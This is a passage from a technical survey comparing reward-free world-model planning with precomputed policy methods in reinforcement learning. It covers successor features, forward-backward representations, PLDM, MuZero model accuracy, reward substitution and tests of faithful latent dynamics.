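*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to LeWorldModel's training. The model learns to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as it must during planning. It also learns a new output, R(z, z′, h), which predicts whether the agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. The labels for this output come from recordings. If the agent once took 30 steps to get from one side of the wall to the other, that pair is labeled reachable within 30 steps and unreachable within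 10. Some pairs may be wrongly labeled unreachable because a shorter route exists that nobody recorded.

The planner can then lower the cost of sequences that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable in the remaining time:

C′ = C · max(m, 1 − λR)

Here λ sets the strength of the discount, and the small constant m keeps the cost above zero. With λ = 0.85, a sequence with R = 1 keeps 15% of its original cost.

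Li and colleagues compared this method with a LeWorldModel that had received extra training with its original loss. Success on Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. The gains were smaller on TwoRoom (88.8% to 98.0%), Reacher (82.8% to 87.2%) and OGBench-Cube (72.8% to 76.0%), and success on Push-T barely changed (91.2% to 90.8%). This fits the explanation, since walls create the largest mismatch between visual similarity and travel time.

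The ablation complicates the claim that prediction was already good enough. With the original planner, multi-step prediction alone raised success on Wall from 52.8% to 69.6%, reachability training alone raised it to 60.0%, and the two together raised it to 74.8%. Adding the new planning cost raised it by another 9 points. Much of the problem on Wall was therefore inaccurate prediction over several steps, which a one-step error doesn't reveal. On TwoRoom, reachability training accounted for most of the improvement.

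Reachability training is related to LEXA's temporal distance, since both count steps instead of comparing appearances. But Li and colleagues' model reached only 63.6% on Wall when trained to predict the number of steps directly, compared with 74.8% when trained to give a yes-or-no answer for each step budget.

Distant goals remain difficult to reach. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom that reached 94.0% of goals 25 steps away but only 26.0% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions reached distant goals most often, though three versions are too few to establish a trend. The paper attributes the failures to the planner's objective rather than the model's predictions.

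*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from 16 robot-arm tasks. A model could guide planning only when the target lay near the end of the imagined trajectory. The researchers also replaced the learned model with the real simulator to separate prediction errors from the effect of distance. If the goal is 100 steps away and each plan covers 25, no candidate plan should reach it, so the planner must use latent distance to judge which one has made the most progress. LEXA's value head was designed to estimate progress beyond the imagined trajectory, but the agent had to learn it by practising with many goals in advance.

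## Comparisons on fixed data: planning against precomputed policies

A planner searches for good actions after it receives a goal or a reward. In a rival approach, the agent first learns a large family of policies from reward-free data, then only has to choose one of them once it receives a reward. Both approaches can learn from the same recordings, so researchers can compare them without differences in exploration affecting the result.

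### Successor features

One version of this approach starts with a list of d features, φ(s), which are numbers that describe a state. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features of the states that follow:

ψ_π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ₊₁)]

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz, where the weight vector z depends only on the task, then the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards is ψ_π(s, a)ᵀz. The vector ψ_π(s, a) depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the task.

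Before it knows the reward, the agent trains one network, ψ(s, a, z), on many randomly chosen task vectors. Each task vector has its own policy, which picks the action with the highest value of ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz. When a reward arrives, linear regression on a set of labelled states gives the task vector

z_r = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr],

and the agent runs the policy for z_r. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the agent has learned ψ exactly, this policy is optimal.

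For example, suppose a cart runs on a circular track with four stations, numbered 0 to 3. At each step it can stay or move one station in either direction. Touati and colleagues point out that one cosine and one sine are enough for an agent to reach any point on a loop, so the features are cos(90° × s) and sin(90° × s), where s is the station number. The new reward is 1 at station 1 and 0 elsewhere.

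| Station | Features | New reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |

If the data cover the stations equally, E[φφᵀ] has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and E[φr] is (0, 0.25), so the regression gives z = (0, 0.5). The stored policy for this z moves the cart to station 1 and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, moving from station 0 to station 1 gives ψ = (0, 10) and a score of 5. Waiting one step first scores 4.5, and moving to station 3 scores 3.55. The policy therefore picks the correct move even though the fitted reward is wrong at two stations.

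If the reward is 1 at both station 0 and station 2, their features cancel out, so z is (0, 0) and every action scores 0. The agent then can't favor the rewarded stations, even if it has learned to reach all four. A third feature, equal to 1 at stations 0 and 2 and −1 at the other two, would fix this. In general, the method can only approximate rewards outside the span of its features (the set of all their weighted sums). A planner with an accurate world model doesn't have this restriction, because it can apply the reward function to each state it predicts.

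### Forward-backward representations

Successor features need a separate method for choosing φ. Forward-backward (FB) representations learn the features and the policies together. They approximate the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′, as a product of two learned vectors:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where the policy for z will go from here, the backward vector B describes the state it might reach, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of that state in the data. For a new reward, the agent averages over its labelled data to get

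z_r = E[r(s)B(s)],

then picks the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. If the task is to reach a single state g, the task vector is just B(g).

If the approximation of M were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for every reward, but exactness requires infinitely many features in a continuous environment. With d features, the guarantee covers only rewards in the span of B, so FB has the same kind of limit as successor features. FB's advantage is that it chooses the features that best describe long-term movement through the environment.

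Long-term state visits are easier to compress than single steps. Over one short time step, a robot's state barely changes, so the transition matrix is close to the identity matrix, which a few features approximate badly. Over longer periods, different starting points tend to lead to similar distributions of states, which fewer numbers can summarise. However, FB has to learn the long-term future of many policies, while a world model only has to learn what happens after each action.

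### Tests against an agent that knows the reward

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten ways of choosing successor features on 13 tasks, using a maze and three simulated robots. The agents learned from datasets collected by exploration agents. For each robot task, the researchers then revealed the reward at 10,000 states. As a reference, they trained offline TD3, a model-free agent, on the same datasets with the task's reward.

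FB averaged 81% of the reference score, and 85% on the best of the three datasets. Laplacian features, which are similar for states close together in time and uncorrelated across the whole dataset, averaged 74%. The other features, including those from networks trained to predict the next state, gave inconsistent results. Plan2Explore's zero-shot average was also 81% of its reference, but the two figures measure different gaps because Plan2Explore's reference agent collected its own data while learning the task.

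The maze results show that features can contain all the relevant information and still be unsuitable. The agent's coordinates, x and y, fully describe its position. But a weighted sum ax + by can only reward moving as far as possible in one direction, so no task vector can represent the goal of stopping in the middle of a room. A planner could use the same coordinates because it can compute the distance to the goal directly.

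### Behavioural foundation models in 2026

Researchers now use the term "behavioural foundation models" for agents that store policies for many rewards. Much recent work on them concerns the features, the choice of task vectors and data quality.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, get their features from a training objective that world models also use. They train an encoder and a dynamics model to predict latent states five steps ahead, then use the encoder's output as φ. With prediction alone, the features of different states became more and more alike during training, which narrowed the range of rewards they could express. A penalty prevents this:

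‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²

The method pushes the features to be uncorrelated and equally strong. Over 16 tasks with simulated robots and a point in a maze, its average return was 586, compared with 576 for FB, 580 for a related method called PSM and 170 for features from an untrained network. The overall difference from FB is negligible, but the gap varied a lot between tasks. FB did much better at flipping the walker (977 against 493), and the new method did better at making the quadruped jump (733 against 567).

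On datasets with narrower coverage, latent prediction beat the other methods on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to its learning only from recorded actions. Methods based on successor measures estimate what would follow actions chosen by their own policies, and those actions may be missing from the data. These results suggest that a world model's training objective can produce useful features even if the agent never plans with the model.

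Stored policies can also perform badly when actions are missing from the data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB predicted higher values as its datasets became smaller and poorer, although the resulting policies performed badly. When Jeen removed every leftward action from the data in one maze test, FB failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that penalised high values for unrecorded actions reached both. Agents trained on poor data and then on a better dataset did no better than agents trained only on the better dataset. Pretrained world models have generally gained more from further training.

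The training tasks can be poorly chosen as well. Most methods draw task vectors uniformly from a sphere, but a robot's possible behaviours may vary along only a few directions in feature space. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the policies' average successor features. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show that the expected variance in return between policies is

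(1/d) Σᵢ λᵢ.

If extra features add little new variation in behaviour, this average shrinks and the agent is less able to tell good policies from bad ones. Bendib and colleagues instead draw task vectors from the feature sums of recorded movements. This raised zero-shot scores by an average of 20% on three simulated robots, but it can't help with rewards outside the features' span.

### Choosing the right stored policy

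An agent may have a suitable policy but fail to select it. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove that the loss in value from using a fitted reward is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞,

where ΔM is the difference between the future visits of the chosen policy and those of the best one, and Δr is the error in the fitted reward. The loss is zero if the two policies visit the same states, even when the fitted reward is wrong. This is what happened on the circular track, where the fitted reward had the wrong size but still peaked at the right station.

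If only a few of the labelled states have a high reward, the regression with the best overall fit may be accurate for the many low-reward states but wrong for the few that matter. Tu and colleagues start from the z that regression gives and adjust it to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones. On OGBench, a set of navigation and object-handling tasks, this raised FB's average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8%. The gain was larger for TD-JEPA, which learns its features by predicting long-term changes in latent states. Its success rate rose from 32.6% to 45.3%.

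The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the stored policies unchanged, so the agents already had better policies than the ones that regression selected. Adding features doesn't solve the selection problem. In one maze with a simulated ant, success with ordinary regression fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while the adjusted method reached 79.6% with 500. Object handling remains difficult, and even after the adjustment, FB succeeded on only 3.1% of the two-cube tasks.

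Without labelled states, the agent has to search for the task vector by acting. Bagot and colleagues propose an algorithm that favours policies with a high estimated return and policies that would visit states whose features are still uncertain. In a grid of 81 squares, it found the right policy after about 100 to 150 steps. The agent explored only differences its features could represent, which saves time, but it can miss a reward that depends on something else.

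### PLDM and its planner

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compare planning directly with stored policies. Their method, Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), trains an encoder and a dynamics model without a decoder or a reward head. Starting from the encoding of the first image, the model makes a chain of predictions ẑₜ, and the main loss is their squared distance from the encodings of the real images:

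L = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖²

Other loss terms prevent collapse. They keep each feature varying across the data and over time, reduce correlations between features, and train a small network to recover each action from the latent states before and after it.

To reach a goal image with encoding z_g, the planner samples 500 action sequences and looks for one with a low total cost:

C = Σₜ ‖z_g − ẑₜ‖

PLDM gives more weight to action sequences with lower costs and replans as it acts. The goal-image planners in the previous section mostly judge a sequence by its final state. PLDM adds up the distance to the goal at every step, so it also favours getting close to the goal early.

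Sobal and colleagues compare PLDM with five model-free methods. HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction through it. The other four train policies that take a goal as input. GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to the goal, GCIQL estimates the value of each action, HIQL adds a second policy that proposes intermediate goals, and CRL learns which states and actions tend to lead to which goals.

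### Varying the recordings

The first environment, Two-Rooms, is a small image of two rooms connected by one door. A dot has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. The best dataset contains 3 million transitions from 91-step episodes. The dot usually keeps moving in roughly the same direction, and about 35% of the episodes pass through the door. Sobal and colleagues vary the number of transitions, the length of the episodes, the share of episodes with purposeful movement, and whether any episodes cross between the rooms. With the maze datasets described below, there are 23 datasets in total.

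The table shows average success rates over three training runs. Both datasets contain 3 million transitions.

| Method | Good data | No episodes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

When the data is good, PLDM does worse than the other methods. Sobal and colleagues suggest that this is because the other methods learn from how well the recorded dot moves, while a dynamics model learns only what each action does. When the data contains no door crossings, PLDM's success rate falls by more than half but is still higher than those of the four goal-conditioned methods. Those methods mostly train on pairs of states from the same episode, so they never see a start in one room paired with a goal in the other.

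Solving that version of the task requires stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings. Sobal and colleagues list stitching among the strengths of planning, but their results show this advantage only over the goal-conditioned methods. HILP, which also uses a stored policy, succeeds every time. The structure of its latent space seems to matter more here than whether the agent plans.

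HILP and PLDM still work well when the training episodes are only 16 steps long, even though the longest routes take about 90 steps. The goal-conditioned methods fail in this setting. HILP and PLDM also perform best when the training data comes from random movement, which keeps the dot close to its starting point. PLDM's clearest advantage in Two-Rooms is with small datasets. It succeeds almost half the time after training on only a few thousand transitions, whereas HILP needs more data than any other method.

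### New mazes and a new task

The second environment tests whether the methods can handle walls in new places. An agent with momentum moves through a maze on a 4 × 4 grid and observes its velocity and an image of the maze. Each training dataset has 1 million transitions from random actions, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. The test uses 40 new layouts, with the start and the goal at least three cells apart.

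When Sobal and colleagues trained and tested the six methods on a single maze, all of them succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials. On new layouts, PLDM did best and reached goals reliably even after training on only five mazes, while the other methods failed. Every method except PLDM got worse as the number of grid cells that differed between the test maze and the most similar training maze increased. Each level of difference had only 25 trials, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

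The likely explanation is that the world model only has to learn that the agent can't move through the walls shown in the image, and the planner can then work out a route through a new arrangement. A stored policy has to infer the right direction from the whole maze, and five mazes provide few examples of how a wall in one corner affects the best route in another corner.

Planning may not explain the whole advantage. In this environment, PLDM's dynamics model is a small convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every position in the image. All walls here behave alike, so this design probably helps the model predict new layouts.

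Sobal and colleagues also test the Two-Rooms agents, without retraining them, on a new task in which the agent must avoid a pursuer for 100 steps. PLDM's planner reverses the sign of its cost to maximise the latent distance from the pursuer, and HILP reverses its direction of movement. PLDM escapes more effectively than HILP and keeps a greater distance. The goal-conditioned policies can't attempt the task because they can only pursue goals.

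This supports the idea that a planner can reuse its model for a different objective, but reversing a distance is a small change compared with switching to a reward for speed or for keeping a mug upright. The comparison also leaves out FB, which accepts any reward function. HILP's weaker result therefore doesn't show that planning generally handles new rewards better than stored policies.

### What fixed data controls for

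All the methods here train on the same transitions, unlike the agents in the cheetah test, so differences in exploration can't explain the results. The experiments test how best to use reward-free recordings. They still don't compare reward-free models with single-reward ones, because none of the agents learns from task reward.

The methods were also not always tuned equally, even when they had the same data. For Two-Rooms, Sobal and colleagues adjusted PLDM's learning rate and loss weights for many of the datasets, but used one set of settings for each of the other methods. This may have helped PLDM on the smaller and poorer datasets. In the maze experiments, they tuned every method for each dataset.

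The navigation tasks leave out much of what makes robot control difficult. The agent chooses only two numbers at each step, so 500 random sequences cover the options fairly well. It never has to push or grasp an object, the dynamics are deterministic, and the image shows everything except velocity. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to physical robots. Researchers have tested stored policies on harder control problems, but without comparing them to a planner. Jajoo and colleagues, for example, used 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions.

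### The cost of planning

PLDM takes 13.44 seconds to run a 200-step episode in Two-Rooms, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL and 0.16 for HIQL. This works out to about 67 milliseconds per step for PLDM and less than one millisecond for the precomputed policies. At about 15 decisions per second, PLDM is fast enough for a slow-moving robot but not for one that has to correct its balance hundreds of times per second. Planning less often would reduce the average time per step, and in the maze experiments PLDM replanned only every fourth step.

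Stored policies also take a lot of computation, but the agent does it before it knows the task. For each simulated robot, Jajoo and colleagues train the features for 2 million updates and the policies for another 3 million. Imagination training falls between the two approaches, since it needs a separate training run for each new reward but no search when the agent acts. If a desk robot gets a new task every few minutes, a stored policy avoids a long wait each time. If its owner rarely changes the task, training one policy in the world model may take less computation than preparing for thousands of rewards that never come up. For robots that have to react quickly, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the planner.

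## Tests of models trained for a single reward

None of the fixed-data comparisons included a model trained for a single reward, but other researchers have tested such models. They have examined how well the models evaluate unfamiliar policies, tried to recover physical quantities from the models' latent states, and planned with the models after removing the reward and value heads.

### The case for specialising

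Training for one reward can make better use of limited capacity, as Grimm and colleagues found with small value-equivalent models. If a robot arm on a desk only moves a mug, a model that uses capacity to predict shadows crossing the wall has less left for predicting the mug.

*TaskSense* (2026) applies the same idea to the input. It gives a reconstruction-based world model an attention mechanism that uses the current latent state to filter each image before encoding. The agent matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and consistently beat it when the images contained distractions. In *VIGOR* (2026), the decoder-free TD-MPC2 also outperformed the Dreamer agents across a range of control tasks.

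These agents faced the same task in training and testing, so the results show the benefit of specialising but not its cost.

### How much one reward teaches the latent state

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested a world model in an artificial environment. Four slowly changing numbers determined part of each camera image, and a much more variable distractor determined the rest. A linear readout could recover the four numbers from the image with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.85. Vakalis trained a DreamerV3-style model on these images and on a prediction target computed from the four numbers, then froze the model and tried to recover the numbers from its latent state.

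When the target was a single value, R² was only 0.10. When the target contained all four numbers, it was 0.765. The training loss is a single number in both cases, so the difference comes from how many independent predictions it combines. If L is the vector of the four numbers, Σ is its covariance matrix and the model has to predict Y = UᵀL, the number of independent predictions is

rank(UᵀΣU).

A single linear value has rank one. When Vakalis raised the rank from one to four, the number of recoverable directions in the latent state matched the rank at each step. This fits the results of Chen, Wang and Li, whose reward-aware predictor transferred well after training on 32 different rewards.

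Other parts of the loss can train a model to represent information that the reward doesn't require. Vakalis found that a single reward is enough when reconstruction already captures the relevant numbers. Reconstruction didn't capture them in the main experiment because the distractor dominated the reconstruction loss. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct its observations, so it may retain information about the drawer and the lamp while it learns to move a mug, as long as both are easy to see.

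The experiment was deliberately simple, with linear targets and a prediction head that could read only one part of the latent state. A nonlinear reward can depend on several directions, so the limit of one direction per reward doesn't hold in general.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

A new reward usually calls for a new policy, so a reusable model has to predict the results of actions that the old policy rarely took. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this without changing the reward. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they ran a sequence of h actions both in the real environment and in the model, then compared the discounted rewards:

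error = |Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₖ|, for k from 0 to h − 1.

Here rₖ is the real reward at step k and r̂ₖ is the model's prediction.

The researchers first used actions from the agent's own policy, which had collected the training data. They measured the error up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same horizons used in training. The error was close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily with each step. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for this policy, for which it should be most accurate.

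The next test covered every possible action sequence of 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 steps in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested good policies. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only 5 steps. Over 50 steps, the errors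 were much larger in all three games and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

These errors limit planning. MuZero normally uses its policy prior and value head to guide search. He et al. replaced the value head with random rollouts inside the model and compared searches with and without the prior. Without the prior, planning with the learned model was somewhat useful in Cart Pole but did far worse than planning with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely.

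Adding the prior helped because it saved computation and kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. This may explain why Walker and colleagues' Crafter agent lost performance when they reset its policy prior. But when the reward changes, the old prior may steer the search away from the actions the new task needs.

The experiments don't show that the reward loss caused the errors. MuZero's data came from its own policy, and any model is likely to be less accurate for actions that are rare in its training data. He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a reward-free model trained on the same data. They suggest that reconstruction or latent-consistency losses might generalise better when data are limited, because these losses provide more information per example.

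### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added self-supervised losses to MuZero. One version reconstructed the image, a contrastive version learned to pick out the correct future image from a set of alternatives, and a self-predictive version learned to predict its own future latent states. All three kept the reward, value and policy losses, so they were still trained on reward, with an additional source of information.

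In Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, the agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new levels with the same rules and rewards but different layouts and backgrounds. In Meta-World, the agents trained on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks and then attempted tasks with new reward functions, without further training. Procgen scores are normalised so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. Meta-World scores are success rates.

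| Agent | New Procgen levels | New tasks after 10 | New tasks after 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no world model | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 | 17.8% | 16.0% |

All three extra losses helped on new levels, but the benefit depended on the variety of the training data. The best version scored 0.13 with 10 training levels and 0.47 with 100, compared with 0.07 and 0.29 for ordinary MuZero.

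Decoded images suggest that the extra losses helped MuZero learn the task's dynamics. Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on ordinary MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder's training affect those states. In the maze game Chaser, the decoder could locate the player's character precisely in the current frame but not in the model's predictions of later frames. With reconstruction in the loss, the model could track the character over several steps. The character's position matters for the reward in Chaser, so reward alone had not taught ordinary MuZero to keep information that its own task required.

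The extra losses did not clearly help on new tasks. The contrastive and self-predictive versions did worse than ordinary MuZero, partly because they had learned the 10 training tasks less well (78.1% and 82.5% success, compared with 97.6% for ordinary MuZero). After 10 million frames of practice on the new tasks, success was higher with reconstruction than without it, at 97.5% compared with 94.1% in the 10-task experiment and 81.7% compared with 76.7% in the 45-task one. But reconstruction didn't reduce the total number of failures during practice, and some of these results come from only two training runs.

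Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so it may not have covered what the new tasks needed. Gradients from the old rewards may also have made the latent state encode the wrong features. A third possibility is that the agents modeled the dynamics accurately but scored poorly because they failed to identify the new task. They were not given the new reward function and had to infer the task from their last 15 observations and the rewards they received.

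The last explanation makes the Meta-World results a poor test of the world model alone. The Procgen results are clearer, but they cover new layouts with the same reward as in training. Together, the two sets of results show that a better model of the environment can improve generalisation without improving transfer to new rewards.

### Substituting the reward function

An agent doesn't have to discover a new reward if its model can accept one directly. Tamassia and colleagues designed their neurosymbolic world model for this purpose. It is a version of DreamerV3 that predicts reward in two stages. A small network first estimates a set of named properties s, such as the agent's coordinates, from the recurrent state h and the latent state z. A known reward function then uses only those properties:

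p(r | z, h) = Σₛ p(r | s) p(s | z, h).

The sum runs over all possible values of the properties and becomes an integral when they are continuous. The first factor defines the task, and the second depends on the model. To change the task, the user replaces only the first factor.

For example, suppose an agent in a grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching the square (x_g, y_g). If the model estimates the two coordinates separately, the predicted probability of reward is

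Pr(x = x_g) × Pr(y = y_g).

If the model gives a 90% probability that the agent is in the goal's column and an 80% probability that it is in the goal's row, the product is 0.72. Moving the goal means changing x_g and y_g. The coordinates don't include which way the agent is facing, which it must know to move, but the rest of the latent state can hold that information.

The estimates are useful only if "x" in the model means the real x coordinate. Tamassia and colleagues compared three levels of supervision:

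- With full supervision, the model receives the true properties of every state it visits during training.
- With partial supervision, it receives them only in selected places, such as the centre of each room. An extra loss term discourages overconfident guesses elsewhere, which could otherwise produce false rewards.
- With no supervision, it learns the properties only from their usefulness in predicting the training reward and the end of the episode.

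The agents trained on two flat and two three-dimensional environments with four rooms each, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the room environments, the goal was always in the top-right room during training and in the bottom-left room during the test. In Sokoban, the targets were moved to the opposite side for the test.

Tamassia and colleagues first ran tree search with the new reward, without further training. Across 15 tests of varying difficulty, the fully supervised model succeeded in 75.6% of episodes and the partially supervised one in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures seem to come from the planner. Long distances were a major problem. In the larger three-dimensional environment, the fully supervised agent succeeded in eight of nine episodes from the nearest starting point and in none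 from the farthest.

The researchers then trained a new policy and value head in imagination. The fully supervised agent adapted almost immediately to all five new tasks, and the partially supervised agent struggled only in the larger three-dimensional environment. The researchers gave DreamerV3 new reward labels for its stored data and a new reward head, policy and value head, but it failed on every task. When they also updated its whole world model, it succeeded only in the smallest environment.

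The unsupervised version is the fairest comparison with DreamerV3 because, like DreamerV3, it received no property labels and had to learn the new reward from relabelled data. It adapted to four of the five tasks, which suggests that predicting reward through a narrow set of properties helps even when nobody labels them. But each agent had collected its own training data, and DreamerV3 had failed to learn the original task in two of the five environments, so its world model may not be the only reason it failed to transfer.

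The method makes the strong assumption that the user can list the relevant properties before training and express every future reward in terms of them. Full supervision also requires a way to measure those properties throughout training. A desk robot trained with labels for the mug's position could be given any new destination for the mug, but the labels wouldn't help it turn on the lamp. The labels also give the model information that DreamerV3 doesn't receive. In an ablation without reconstruction gradients, the supervised agents still performed well, while DreamerV3 failed dramatically. Property labels can therefore replace much of the training signal that a decoder normally provides.

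*BRICKS-WM* (2026) keeps a different part of the model fixed. It separates background dynamics from agent-specific parts, freezes the background module after one task and retrains everything else on the next. When a simulated walker switched between walking and running, the method matched or beat strong conventional agents after 500,000 steps on the new task. This shows that part of a task-trained model can be reused, but it doesn't show that the whole model was ready for a new reward, because walking and running are similar and the agent had plenty of practice.

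### Faithful world models

An agent's success at a task is only indirect evidence that its model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measure the latent dynamics themselves. They define a world model as faithful if, after an initial period for gathering context, it meets two conditions:

1. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding what follows: d(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.
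2. Different physical states always have different latent states, so zₜ = z′ₜ′ implies sₜ = s′ₜ′.

The second condition rules out a model that perfectly predicts how a mug will move but has no record of the lamp. This condition is stricter than value equivalence, which allows a model to merge states that have the same value. A faithful model should be usable for any reward that depends on the physical state.

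To test the first condition, the researchers encode the start of a recorded episode and let the model predict H steps ahead using the recorded actions. They then compare its prediction, ẑ_H, with the encoding of what really happened. The result is called latent rollout consistency:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H).

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average latent state. Collapsed latent states can score well, so a high score isn't enough on its own. The researchers test the second condition separately by training small networks to recover positions and velocities from the frozen latent states.

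Each model has its own latent space, which could make scores hard to compare across models. The researchers also converted the predictions into physical quantities and scored those, and the two sets of scores agreed closely (Spearman correlation 0.81).

### Accurate control with inaccurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied these tests to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the reward-free model of Maes and colleagues. They used three simple systems: a pendulum that must swing upright, a cart that must swing up and balance a pole, and a two-joint arm that must reach a target. They trained each model on either exact physical states or camera images, with four training runs per combination. The main test data were 1,000 episodes of random actions for each system.

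The table shows the results for the cart and pole, with velocity error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled labels.

| Model | LRC at 10 steps, states | LRC at 10 steps, images | Velocity error, states | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.28% | 9.51% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.18% | 11.45% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.73% | 10.16% |

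When trained on camera images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards, although their predictions soon became unreliable. LeWorldModel's predictions were highly consistent over 10 steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when trained on physical states.

Part of the difficulty is that a single image doesn't show speed. Across the three systems, the networks generally recovered positions well from either kind of input, but they recovered velocities much less accurately when the models had trained on images. Giving the encoder the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency on the cart and pole from 29.6% to 80.8%. Its reward hardly changed, which suggests that its controller had not depended on accurate predictions over 10 steps.

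The agents can do this because neither needs long predictions while acting. *VIGOR* notes that Dreamer's policy acts without imagined trajectories. TD-MPC2's planner predicted only three steps ahead here.

A model with a low consistency score can still be useful for planning. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true dynamics and added noise only to its encoder. Consistency fell sharply as small encoding errors grew over the rollout, but the reward could stay high because the planner replanned from each new observation.

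### Planning without the task heads

The researchers then tested whether TD-MPC2's dynamics could support planning alone. They froze the encoder and dynamics and removed the reward, value and policy heads. In their place, they trained a small network g to convert latent states into physical ones. A planner searched for actions that would bring the predicted physical state close to a goal state s*:

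C = Σₕ Σᵢ wᵢ (g(zₜ₊ₕ)ᵢ − s*ᵢ)².

The weights wᵢ determine how much each quantity matters. For the pendulum, the goal was an upright pole at rest, and the cost gave angular velocity much less weight than the angle. The planner used the cross-entropy method. For the two swing-up tasks, it sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds.

The models trained on physical states matched the original controller, with a return of about 900 out of 1,000 on the swing-up tasks. The planner had to plan at least 20 to 50 steps ahead, because a pole has to swing back and forth before reaching the top. With 10 steps or fewer, it did little better than random actions.

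The models trained on images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart and pole, no matter how far ahead they planned. Their errors built up before the swing was complete. On the reaching task, both kinds of model scored about 950 when planning one step ahead, since moving straight towards the target is enough.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the task heads had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. The original controller needed accurate predictions for only three steps, and the value head had already learned which states led to success. A new reward would remove that help, so the dynamics TD-MPC2 learned from images would have to support long plans, which they couldn't do here even for the original task. The conversion network may account for some of the drop, because it was trained on encoded observations and might convert predictions poorly when they drift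 away from those observations.

Value heads can contain a lot of information about the dynamics, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract it. In a deterministic environment, the value of an action equals the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of that state. If this total is different for every state, the action's value identifies the next state. In a maze, two squares equally far from the exit have the same total, so the method can't distinguish them. For most reward functions in a finite deterministic environment, such ties don't occur, so exact values for a single reward are enough to recover all the dynamics.

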